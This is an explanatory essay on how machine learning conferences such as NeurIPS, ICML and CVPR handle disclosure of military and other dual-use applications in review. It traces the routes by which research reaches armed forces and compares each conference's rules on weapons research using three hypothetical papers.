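# Dual-use disclosure in machine learning conference review

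## What is dual-use disclosure, and where does it enter conference review?

Dual-use disclosure is the practice of stating, in a research paper or its submission forms, how people could use the work for military or otherwise harmful purposes. In machine learning, it happens mainly at conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Under measures their organisers have added over the years, authors write about the wider effects of their work and fill in a checklist, reviewers can send a paper to a second set of readers who know ethics or law, and authors who release a risky model should add safeguards. These measures cover ethics in general, including crowdworkers' wages and the energy used in training, so military use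 is one concern among many.

### What counts as dual use

Export officials use "dual use" for things with both civilian and military applications. The European Union's definition, which *Thorny Roses* (2023) quotes in a discussion of misuse in language technology, covers goods, software and technology with both. US export rules include terrorism alongside military uses. Biologists use the term differently, for certain kinds of research. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that in 2004 the US National Research Council applied it to research whose results someone could directly misapply in ways that harm agriculture, the environment or national security, and that a federal biosecurity board adopted that definition in 2007.

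Something can be dual use in one sense but not the other. A tracking program that an army buys and uses lawfully is dual use to an export official, although nobody has misused it. A chatbot that helps swindlers write letters is dual use in the biologists' sense but may have no military use. Conference organisers mix the two senses, so the workable definition is a broad one, in which research or technology is dual use if it can serve both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) ends. The drawback is that authors can disclose a dual use in good faith, such as fake product reviews, and never mention armed forces. A purely military definition also has a drawback, since *Thorny Roses* finds that the EU wording fits only some projects in language processing.

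Military-relevant work is a narrower idea and comes in three kinds. The first is research designed for armed forces, such as a targeting system that picks out vehicles in sensor images and ranks them for attack. The second is research on tasks that armed forces need done, even if others need them too. For example, a method for tracking people in drone video can follow a lost hiker or a soldier. The third is general methods that armed forces adopt later, such as general language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. A position paper at ICML 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describes arms makers and defence contractors forming partnerships with AI companies, with plans to build the most capable models into defence applications.

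What authors can reasonably disclose differs a great deal across these cases. The builders of a targeting system know what it is for, and people who write a drone tracker can make a good guess. But a training technique may end up, three years later, in a language model that a contractor licenses. Its inventors can foresee little of this when they submit, so asking them will mostly produce speculation.

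### Why conferences, and how large they are

In many sciences, results are formally published in journals, but in computer science a conference paper can be the formal publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) call conferences a terminal publication venue in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study of reviewing at ICML. They note that reviewers read full papers, while other fields' conferences may take only abstracts, and that researchers often rate a conference paper as high as a journal article or higher. Machine learning also has journals, which accept papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three of these journals in its December 2026 meeting, alongside the thousands accepted through its own review.

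NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Five years earlier, it had received 9,467 submissions. For the 2025 conference, the organisers recruited 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers and recommend decisions, and 199 senior area chairs to oversee the area chairs. The program chairs, who run the process and make the final decisions, concede that growth brings in less experienced people and that the existing pool may lack expertise in some new topics.

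Ethics reviewers are far scarcer than ordinary reviewers. Kim and colleagues count 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers and 56 ethics reviewers at ICML 2026. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. At five papers each, 56 people could read 280 papers once, a little over 1% of ICML's submissions. A conference this size can't have specialists read every paper, so ethics review depends heavily on which papers the ordinary reviewers refer.

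### One paper, from submission to release

A hypothetical university group has developed a method for tracking individual people in drone footage, intended for search and rescue, and plans to submit it to NeurIPS 2026. Their research will be mostly finished by the time they open the submission form. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and finished most of the experiments before any reviewer sees the paper.

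The NeurIPS *Call For Papers 2026* set deadlines of 4 May for the abstract and 6 May for the full paper. Two of the disclosure devices enter at submission, and one of them is the broader-impact statement, which discusses the good and bad consequences the work may have for society. In 2020, NeurIPS required the statement as a separate section outside the page limit. The next year, NeurIPS (2021) let authors put the discussion anywhere in the paper but counted it towards the limit, which rose from eight pages to nine. The 2026 rules are much the same. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lets authors put the discussion in the introduction, the conclusion or even the supplementary material, which reviewers are not required to read.

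The other device is the paper checklist, and it is compulsory: NeurIPS rejects papers that lack it without review. Authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. Three of the questions bear on dual use:

- Question 9 is whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which among much else rules out work whose main goal is to make weapons deadlier.
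- Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society.
- Question 11 is whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The word "dual-use" appears in the guidance to this one.

None of the checklist questions is specifically about military use. The drone group could answer yes to question 10 by discussing only privacy and surveillance, which the guidance gives as examples of harm. Researchers who develop generic methods have even less to disclose, because the guidance does not require them to point out that a better general-purpose training algorithm could speed up someone's harmful model. This exemption sensibly limits busywork, but it also covers many general methods that armed forces may later adopt. Answering "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection.

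NeurIPS hides authors' identities from reviewers and asks authors to leave acknowledgments out of their submissions. Authors declare their funding, including government grants, only in the final version of an accepted paper. If a defence ministry paid for a drone tracker, reviewers would not learn this from the submission, and if the program chairs rejected the paper, the group would never have to declare the funding. The sponsor's name adds little for most ethical problems, such as bad consent forms, but when the concern is military use, it can be the best clue to what a method is for.

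Reviewers then had from 29 May to 25 June to assess the paper, according to NeurIPS's published timetable. Each reviewer scores the paper and answers a question on ethical concerns, where ticking a box raises an ethics flag, which is a request for ethics review. The boxes cover eight areas, including data privacy, discrimination, environmental impact, "safety and security" and human rights, which includes surveillance. There is no box for military use, so a reviewer worried about soldiers using the tracker would have to tick safety or human rights instead.

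Dual-use problems can skip ethics review at NeurIPS, which tells reviewers to take clear-cut cases straight to the area chair. Its two examples are a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. When that discussion is missing, the handbook leaves open whether to ask for a revision or to reject the paper and encourage submission to another conference. Area chairs serve for their technical expertise and may have none in weapons, law or export control.

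Ethics review, a second reading by reviewers the organisers recruit for that purpose, ran mainly from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Ethics reviewers comment on risks and recommend mitigations, meaning steps that reduce a risk. They cannot reject papers, but in extreme cases the program chairs can, regardless of a paper's scientific quality. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, so outsiders see an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish the review.

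On 22 July the drone group would have received its reviews. Authors had five days to write a first response of up to 10,000 characters per review, then a week to discuss the paper with reviewers and the area chair. They could not upload a revised paper. If an ethics reviewer had asked the group to blur faces in its data or restrict access to the code, the group could only have promised to do so at this stage. From 3 to 10 August the reviewers and the area chair talked among themselves. The organisers commit to letting authors answer ethics comments, but a comment from the last days of the emergency period would arrive after the discussion had closed to authors.

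The decision came on 24 September. Accepted authors prepare a final version with one extra page, and the checklist is published with it. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, so readers can compare what the authors promised with what they delivered, at least where the ethics review is also public.

Authors still have to decide whether to release the code, the data and the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it. Organisers strongly encourage releasing code and data with accepted papers, for good scientific reasons, but they also want safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. The drone group could restrict use through a licence, grant access on request, or choose staged release, publishing in steps or to selected users first. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate breaches of its code of ethics after publication and to revoke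 a paper's published status, though this would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Preprints come first

Authors often post a preprint, a public version on an online repository or a personal website, before or during review. Much of this procedure therefore makes less sense than it would if papers stayed private until the conference published them. NeurIPS allows preprints, and its template has a setting that produces a version with the authors' names and a footer reading "Preprint. Work in progress." Authors may distribute that version as they like, as long as they do not name the conference or advertise the preprint aggressively.

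Groups have understandable reasons to post preprints early, since review takes almost five months and a public preprint establishes when they had their result. NeurIPS strengthens the motive by treating preprints like published papers when it decides whose work came earlier. But the effect on disclosure is severe. If the drone group posts its paper and code in April and the first ethics reviewer looks at it in July, any engineer, military or civilian, will have been able to download the code for three months before the reviewer can recommend holding it back.

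Rejection does not keep a result private. NeurIPS gives authors two weeks to choose whether to make a rejected paper public on its review site. According to Nishi and colleagues, ICLR releases all submissions and reviews once the decisions are out. ICLR (2026) rejected 8,408 papers in its latest round and accepted 5,355. Authors can also resubmit elsewhere, and reviewers at the next venue may never hear that anyone raised a concern. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, since that could reveal who the authors are. Program chairs can withhold the prestige of an accepted paper, which researchers badly want for jobs and funding. The threat of rejection therefore has some force while a decision is pending, but it does very little to control what armed forces can read.

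### Three tests

A disclosure practice can fail at three points for military-relevant work, and it can be tested at each one. Organisers may ask only about harm in general, not about military use. Authors and reviewers may miss papers that matter, such as a drone tracker designed with hikers in mind. Disclosure may also change the wording of a paper without changing the method, data or release.

Critics of the whole approach press the last test hardest. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that paperwork can do harm because people come to treat a record of deliberation as a substitute for a changed decision. That is plausible, but their support is a toy model whose parameters they chose, so settling the question requires looking at real papers and reviews.

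Most of that evidence concerns ethics in general. Nishi and colleagues, for instance, read 25 review histories and sorted the concerns under headings such as fairness, privacy and harmful applications, with no separate heading for military use. Such findings may apply fairly well to the drone tracker, whose authors resemble other academics facing an unexpected objection, but they apply less well to a targeting system, whose authors settled its purpose, and probably its customer, long before any reviewer could object.

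## How does machine learning research reach armed forces?

The hypothetical drone tracker could reach soldiers in at least four ways. A defence ministry might fund the research. Army engineers might download the public code. A company might patent a product that builds on the paper, or sell an army a commercial system that includes the method. There is evidence for all four routes, but its quality varies widely, and only some of it shows use on a battlefield.

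### Defence funding

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has funded AI research since the 1960s, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) recount in *The implicated scientist*, a workshop paper that urges researchers to refuse military money. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants site to see what the Pentagon asks for. They kept 7,187 Pentagon documents from late 2007 to late 2023, searched them for AI and related topics, and read a selection closely.

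The Pentagon separates basic research, which is not aimed at a particular product, from applied research, and academics often consider basic grants morally safer. Widder and colleagues found the distinction unclear. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, officials invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. When the Army Research Office invited work on lidar (laser ranging) from historically Black colleges, it suggested "remote sensing over the battlefield, e.g., in support of field artillery targeting" as a use.

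Some military funding calls specify a military use. In 2010 DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, announced a programme called Mind's Eye to develop a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building. A university team could use this funding to write an ordinary paper on recognising actions in video.

Calls for proposals show what officials hoped to buy, but not who won the money, what the winners built, or whether soldiers ever used it. Widder and colleagues also did not try to measure how common each kind of call is. Some universities get a large share of their research funding from the Pentagon. At Carnegie Mellon the share is 42%, and the university insists by default that researchers remain free to publish the results.

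National totals are harder to establish. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose sixteenfold, from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023. Widder and colleagues cite an estimate that defence spending on AI nearly tripled. The first estimate presumably counts the maximum that contracts could pay, and neither separates university research from other spending.

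Military contractors also sponsor the conferences. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched websites, news reports and databases for military or surveillance business. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties alone for another 70 (15%). The sponsors include Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and BAE Systems.

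A sponsor's military tie can be one product line among hundreds, so these percentages are weak evidence of what happens to any given paper. The search also favoured English-language sources, which may partly explain why it found military ties for 38% of American sponsors and only 9% of Chinese ones.

Garcia and Katirai also describe a case where the funder's name could mislead. NATO's science programme funded research on finding landmines by using drones to film trained honeybees gathering over explosive residues. Clearing mines is humanitarian work, and civilians make up 90% of the victims. An army could use the same methods to clear a path for an advance.

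### Uptake of published work

Armed forces don't have to fund a method to use it. Widder and colleagues noticed that new techniques tend to appear in Pentagon funding calls shortly after academics take them up. Military uses are also hard to foresee. In 2017 and 2018 officials were still complaining of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI, and several calls excluded it. By 2024 the fellowship call was promoting AI in applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. If the Pentagon itself doubted that deep learning had military value, the inventors of deep learning could hardly have disclosed that value in a conference paper.

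The best-documented case involves Llama, a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes for anyone to download. Pomfret and Pang (2024), reporting for Reuters, reviewed a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers adapted Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion parameters, into a tool called ChatBIT. They meant it to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions, according to The Japan Times (2024), which carried the same report. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues.

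There is little reason to doubt the adaptation, since the researchers described it in their own paper. There is much less evidence that the army uses the result. Their paper does not specify applications, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes ChatBIT as demonstrated, one step short of deployed, along with Defense Llama, a command and targeting tool from the American company Scale AI. Meta called the Chinese use unauthorised, but it has little control over copies that people have already downloaded, which is also the basic difficulty with staged release.

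People also carry methods into the arms industry. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point to Helsing, a German maker of AI-enabled drones, whose chief scientist used to co-manage Facebook's AI research laboratory. Helsing's researchers have co-authored papers at major AI conferences. Such staff can pick up a useful method at a poster session, and there may be no record of it.

### Patents that cite conference papers

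Research is easier to trace through patents, because they cite the work they draw on. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023) used an existing dataset of citations to find patents that cite papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most cited conference, from 1990 to 2020. Manual checks showed that over 99% of the dataset's links were correct and that it included 78% of the real ones. The resulting corpus contained more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents.

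To decide what counted as surveillance, a team of six read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. They recorded whether each technology drew data from human body parts, whole bodies, human spaces such as homes and streets, or other traces of people's lives. From these they compiled 57 words and phrases that signal surveillance. They tested each candidate by inspecting ten random patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. They then searched all the patents by computer and counted any that contained at least one of the terms as a surveillance patent.

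By this measure, surveillance patents cited half of the 1990s papers that were cited by any patent, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The total number of papers cited by patents also grew, so the number cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. In all, the researchers counted over 11,000 surveillance patents.

The close reading gave similar results. The 2023 preprint reports that 90% of the papers and patents combined extract data about people, although its own counts give 176 out of 200, or 88%. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 gives separate figures of 90% for papers and 86% for patents, according to Nature Asia's press release. Only 1% dealt solely with non-human data. According to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked highest.

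None of these figures measures military use. The word list includes "army", "combat", "enemy" and "military", but also "office", "friend", "purchase", "advertisement" and "hand". A patent for a shopping app or a gesture-controlled television could qualify, as could, in principle, a patent that uses "hand" only in the phrase "on the other hand". Checking ten patents per word guards against the worst of these errors, but it is a small sample. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a much narrower definition in its own count of surveillance research, which covered algorithms, such as facial recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups.

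The 79% also misses some military uses. A missile seeker that picks out tanks collects no data about people, and armed forces can use a method without patenting anything, or keep the patent secret. The figure therefore can't serve as an upper or a lower limit on military use. It is also a share of only the papers that patents cite, and an inventor may cite a paper without relying on it much.

The study establishes that research from an academic conference regularly contributes to surveillance technology, some of which armies and police also want. Patents usually follow papers by three to four years.

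### Sale of commercial models

The most direct evidence of use in war concerns commercial systems. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to detect objects automatically in drone footage. Staff protests at Google, including a 2018 petition with more than 3,000 signatures, led the company not to renew its contract for the project. Palantir, an American data analysis company, now supplies the Maven system. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million for AI work to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make general-purpose models, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

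The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran formally accused the US in November of using Maven and Claude.

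It is much less clear what the AI contributed to any particular strike. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials told the press that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir denies there is evidence against its software, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Researchers whose published methods went into the model are even less likely to find out.

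Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and was rolling out models tuned for military use. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had already happened and had made no operational difference, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar has an interest in saying so. But if his claim is even roughly true, armed forces can replace one company's model with another's fairly easily, and a general training method that several companies use will reach them whichever of those companies they pick.

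### Do researchers know?

Many people who write about military AI believe that researchers don't know how their work might be used in conflicts. The organisers of the AI for Peace workshop (2025), which met at ICLR in April 2026, wrote this of many researchers, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues make much the same claim. It's plausible, given how little Amodei could say about his own company's product, but the evidence is thin. The workshop's organisers cite one 2022 study of awareness among developers of autonomous driving.

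*Thorny Roses* surveyed people in language technology in spring 2022 about harmful reuse of their research in general, and received 48 complete responses. Of these respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When they named specific harms, they mostly mentioned manipulation, oppression and surveillance. In a breakdown of 11 research areas, military applications appear among the main harms for only one, machine learning methods for language. This weakly suggests that people who build general methods think about military use, but it rests on only a handful of answers.

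Two other surveys dealt with attitudes. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors about trust and regulation. CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals about working for the Pentagon and found most of them positive or neutral, as Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense — with caveats* (2020) reported. They were more willing if the funding was only for basic research. But officials describe battlefield uses in funding calls for research they class as basic, so some of those professionals may have been reassured by the label without knowing what it covers.

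*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the US. Students who worried about military uses of their labour and had applied to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft read a list of those companies' military contracts, then answered questions about working there. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of conference authors, showing them who has funded, patented or adapted work like theirs and asking whether they knew.

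### What a reviewer could see in the paper

A conference rule that reviewers flag any paper whose text reveals a military purpose would catch most papers on targeting systems. It would usually miss research on tasks that armed forces need, such as tracking people from the air, because authors can truthfully describe a civilian purpose. It would almost always miss general methods, since nothing in a paper on training language models points to military uses such as ChatBIT or Maven.

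The wording of papers makes this worse. Kalluri and colleagues found that computer vision researchers often use "objects" to mean people as well. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its main text, but its first figure includes the classes "person" and "person sitting" in tiny type. Another mentions no people in its text or figures, but its datasets show pedestrians on a pavement.

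Conferences could base a disclosure rule on a paper's task instead of its stated purpose. Reviewers can usually tell from the figures and data that a method finds people or vehicles, however the introduction describes them. But if 90% of computer vision papers extract data about humans, flagging them all would overwhelm a few dozen ethics reviewers. The rule would have to be narrower, perhaps covering tracking from aircraft or identifying vehicles at long range, and it would still not cover general methods.

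For some papers, the useful facts lie outside the text and become available at different times. When authors submit, they know who funded them and whether they plan to publish weights, though NeurIPS asks about funding only after acceptance. Patents and defence contracts come later. Kalluri and colleagues showed that people can trace public patents afterwards, but by then the conference has long since made its decision.

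## What do conference rules say about weapons research?

Authors can mention only a paper's civilian purpose without saying anything false, so it matters a great deal whether organisers ask about other purposes. In 2026 only NeurIPS refuses a kind of weapons research outright. ICML's *Research Ethics* lists weapons as an example of an application whose risks authors should discuss. The main computer vision conferences, CVPR and ECCV (the European Conference on Computer Vision), ask authors to consider whether their work could be used in a weapon. ICLR, AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences, have no rule on weapons.

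| Conference | Rule on weapons | Consequence for a paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Refuses research whose main goal is deadlier weapons | Program chairs can reject it |
| ICML | Weapons are an example of an application tied to human rights | Authors should discuss the risks |
| CVPR, ECCV | Authors consider whether the work could go into weapons | Rejection only for grave problems, in exceptional cases |
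| ICLR, AAAI | None, but those responsible must justify intended harm | Organisers can reject papers that breach the code |
| ACL Rolling Review | None; surveillance and disinformation are among the listed risks | Answering "no" to the risk question is no ground for rejection |

### The "primary goal" test

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, called it an initial version that would evolve as new applications appeared. The Code's item on safety asks authors to consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could harm, injure or kill people, which easily covers military use. The refusal at the end of the item is much narrower, because NeurIPS declines only "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". The 2026 handbook contains the same sentence on weapons.

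Reviewers see neither names nor funders, so they mostly have to rely on the authors' account of what the work is for. The most relevant part of the NeurIPS submission form is the contribution type, which includes "Use-Inspired" for work whose main contribution is tied to a real-world use. But NeurIPS expects most papers to fall under "General", and authors don't have to name a customer. Authors do have to disclose outside support and financial relationships, such as part-time jobs, from the 36 months before submission. These disclosures are better evidence, but they are made only after the program chairs have accepted the paper.

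The word "primary" might be hard to apply even for someone who knew everything about a project. Suppose a group improves a missile's guidance so that it lands closer to its aim point. The researchers may sincerely want to spare bystanders, while their sponsor wants to destroy more vehicles with fewer missiles, and the same result serves both goals. The Code has no worked examples and no guidance on whose goal counts, so authors who emphasise civilian protection in their abstract have a reasonable case that lethality was secondary.

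The word "lethality" excludes even more. Armed forces need surveillance to find people, logistics to move fuel and ammunition, and software to sort possible targets before a soldier decides whether to fire. All of these help an army to kill, but none makes a weapon deadlier in the ordinary sense. The clause would almost certainly not cover an academic paper on detecting objects in drone footage, which was Project Maven's original task. It is even less likely to cover general methods, since their inventors usually have no weapon in mind. Yet it arguably covers some work that few people would object to, such as making an air-defence missile more likely to destroy incoming drones.

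Other parts of the Code are broader but mostly weaker. Under the surveillance item, researchers should check local law before they collect bulk surveillance data, and nobody should use surveillance to endanger a person's well-being. Under the human rights item, NeurIPS "strongly discourages" work that could help deny people rights such as privacy, health, liberty and security, but its list omits the right to life. Taken literally, the item applies to most of computer vision, since almost any method for finding people in images could be used to violate their privacy, so organisers could hardly enforce it. NeurIPS does firmly prohibit circulating research that facilitates illegal activity, but killing enemy soldiers in war is usually lawful, and investigators may need years to establish whether a particular strike was unlawful.

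There is a decent argument for keeping the refusal narrow. NeurIPS authors come from countries with opposing armies, and CSET's survey suggests that many AI professionals have no objection to defence work. A ban on anything useful to armed forces would exclude a large part of the programme, and reviewers would apply it unevenly. Organisers can at least defend a narrow ban, on papers that set out to make weapons deadlier, to authors from every side. However, a careful author can nearly always avoid the narrow ban.

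Besides rejecting a paper for breaching the Code, NeurIPS can remove offenders from its reviewing system, inform their home institutions, share their identities with sister conferences and sanction them in later years. Outsiders cannot easily learn whether organisers have ever used the weapons clause, because rejected papers become public only if their authors agree, and a group whose paper was rejected over links to weapons has little reason to agree. There would also be no record of anyone the clause discouraged from submitting.

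### Weapons as a topic for discussion

ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS Code but left out the rule against publishing weapons research. Under ICML's guidelines, papers about applications directly connected to human rights, such as weapons, should include a thoughtful discussion of the risks, and authors may also recommend ways to reduce them where appropriate. ICML's page refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion, so reviewers who follow the link will find a ban that ICML has not adopted.

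ICML's ethics flags include a category that covers weapons, "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", so reviewers with concerns about a weapons paper know which flag to choose. NeurIPS does refuse some weapons papers, but the right flag there is less obvious.

The computer vision conferences ask the broadest question. CVPR asks authors to consider whether their work could directly facilitate injury, for example "could it be integrated into weapons or weapons systems?" ECCV asks the same question and credits its guidelines, through CVPR's, to the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines, so the question probably predates the NeurIPS refusal. It is a good question because it concerns what a method can do rather than what its authors intended. The answer is yes for trackers, object detectors and many other methods.

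Under the author guidelines, papers should discuss significant potential harms, even if only reviewers would see them as significant. The CVPR guidelines for reviewers are softer. The organisers encourage this discussion and explain that they want to raise awareness without a formal policy "(yet)". They tell reviewers not to reject a paper solely because the discussion is missing, and to count a meaningful one in the paper's favour. CVPR keeps reviews and author responses permanently private, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers follow these instructions.

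CVPR advises authors to replace a harmful application with a harmless one when the application is incidental to the paper's contribution. Its deliberately extreme example is to replace a classifier of ethnic groups with a classifier of birds. This makes sense when the data about people are the problem, but it could make military work harder to spot. A group with a new method for spotting tanks could demonstrate the method on delivery vans instead, and the paper would be just as useful to an army. CVPR still wants authors to note potential misuses. Disclosure would then depend on that note, which reviewers may not demand.

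### Codes with no rule on weapons

ICLR, AAAI and ACL all draw on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists. The ICLR and AAAI codes share a rule that where harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. Weapons are the obvious case, since few other machine learning systems are meant to hurt anyone. Neither code contains a standard of justification, so an author who believes in national defence and a pacifist reviewer could both apply the rule in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

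ICLR last reviewed its code in August 2020, although the organisers committed in the text to regular reviews, initially every year. They describe the code as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules, but reserve the right to reject work that violates it. Unusually, it applies to sponsors as well as authors. It also requires researchers to give full details of a system's capabilities and limitations to anyone who may deploy it. For a military system that would be an army, so this kind of disclosure informs users more than the public.

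AAAI's code uses the word "military" only in "military status", one of the grounds on which members must not discriminate. Its strongest relevant passage, part of its advice on security, suggests that the best option may be not to build a system whose misuse or harm is predictable. AAAI can reject a paper whose author breaches the code, but its rules for the February 2027 conference make an ethics statement optional and count it toward the seven pages of content. AAAI's list of punishable ethics violations gives nine examples, including plagiarism, duplicate submissions and fake reviewer accounts, but none concerns the subject of the research.

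ACL's rules use "dual use" in another sense. ACL Rolling Review tells authors to consider benefits and harms in three situations: when the technology works as intended, when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. This definition isn't specifically about the military, but it fits military systems better than definitions based on misuse, because a targeting system kills people even when it works as intended. Authors are unlikely to consider this without prompting, since the examples of harmful use are disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. Accepted papers have included their checklist answers as an appendix since EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so readers can at least see what authors wrote.

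ACL's threshold for a serious ethical problem also fits military work poorly. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. Given the Pentagon's long history of funding AI research, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that a defence project is well within those norms. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) adds that a high-stakes field does not justify a flag by itself. This advice was meant to reduce unnecessary flags, and its examples of high-stakes fields are education, medicine and law. A reviewer who applied it to defence would need to find a problem with the particular paper beyond its military purpose.

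Organisers can ban research by subject. The AI for Peace Workshop, which ICLR hosted in April 2026, excluded work that promotes, optimises or deploys military or weapons-related AI, as well as defence research without a critical, ethical or governance perspective. Such a rule would cover the military logistics and surveillance that NeurIPS's clause misses, but it would not exclude a drone tracker built to find hikers. It is also much easier to adopt for a workshop, whose organisers choose a theme and attract people who share it, than for a conference with more than 20,000 submissions.

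### Three papers under the NeurIPS and ICML rules

Three invented papers, one for each kind of military-relevant work, show how much difference the refusal makes:

- a targeting paper, whose authors train a system to find armoured vehicles in infrared images and rank them for attack
- a tracking paper, on the drone tracker for search and rescue
- a training paper, whose authors make it cheaper to adapt an open language model to a small collection of specialist dialogues

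The two conferences clearly differ only on the targeting paper. The NeurIPS program chairs have clear grounds to reject it if its abstract reports more vehicles destroyed per hour. But if the abstract reports fewer civilian lorries mistaken for tanks, the authors can argue that their main goal is to avoid mistakes, though the method may be exactly the same. At ICML, the authors must include a thoughtful discussion of the risks, such as misidentified vehicles or operators who trust the ranking too much. If they do, ICML's guidelines don't prevent publication. A group that NeurIPS rejected could add that discussion and submit the paper to ICML a few months later.

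The tracking paper easily passes the NeurIPS test because its primary goal is to rescue people. Its authors should still consider whether someone could foreseeably use the tracker to kill, and tell readers about consequences they anticipate. ICML expects a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with the method. A reviewer might argue that following individuals from the air is directly connected to human rights, and the authors might reply that mountain rescue is not. A paragraph on privacy would probably satisfy everyone at both conferences. CVPR's question would elicit more from the authors than either rule because they would have to think specifically about weapons, although CVPR would not require them to publish their answer.

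The training paper also passes at NeurIPS. At ICML it may benefit from an explicit exemption, under which authors need not fully address risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The exemption may not apply, however, because the ChatBIT researchers have already adapted an open model to military dialogues, so military use of a cheaper adaptation method has been neither unforeseeable nor speculative since 2024. The paper could say so in a sentence, but hundreds of similar papers could include the same sentence, and readers would learn little from seeing it again. It might still be worth asking for the sentence when a method is particularly suited to specialist data, since its connection to military use is closer.

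### What the EU AI Act adds

ICML has a separate flag for legal compliance, and its guidelines give the European Union's AI Act as an example. Authors must comply with the Act where it applies. ICML lists eight practices that the Act bans, none of which involves weapons. The banned practices include scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work, and most real-time biometric identification by police in public places.

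Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so this part of the flag does not cover them. For example, building a facial recognition database from scraped photographs for commercial sale in Europe breaks the Act, but building one solely for an army does not. A reviewer troubled by the army's database would have to use the human rights category instead. The Act still applies to a product for both rescuers and soldiers, because its use is not exclusively military, but it governs only the civilian use.

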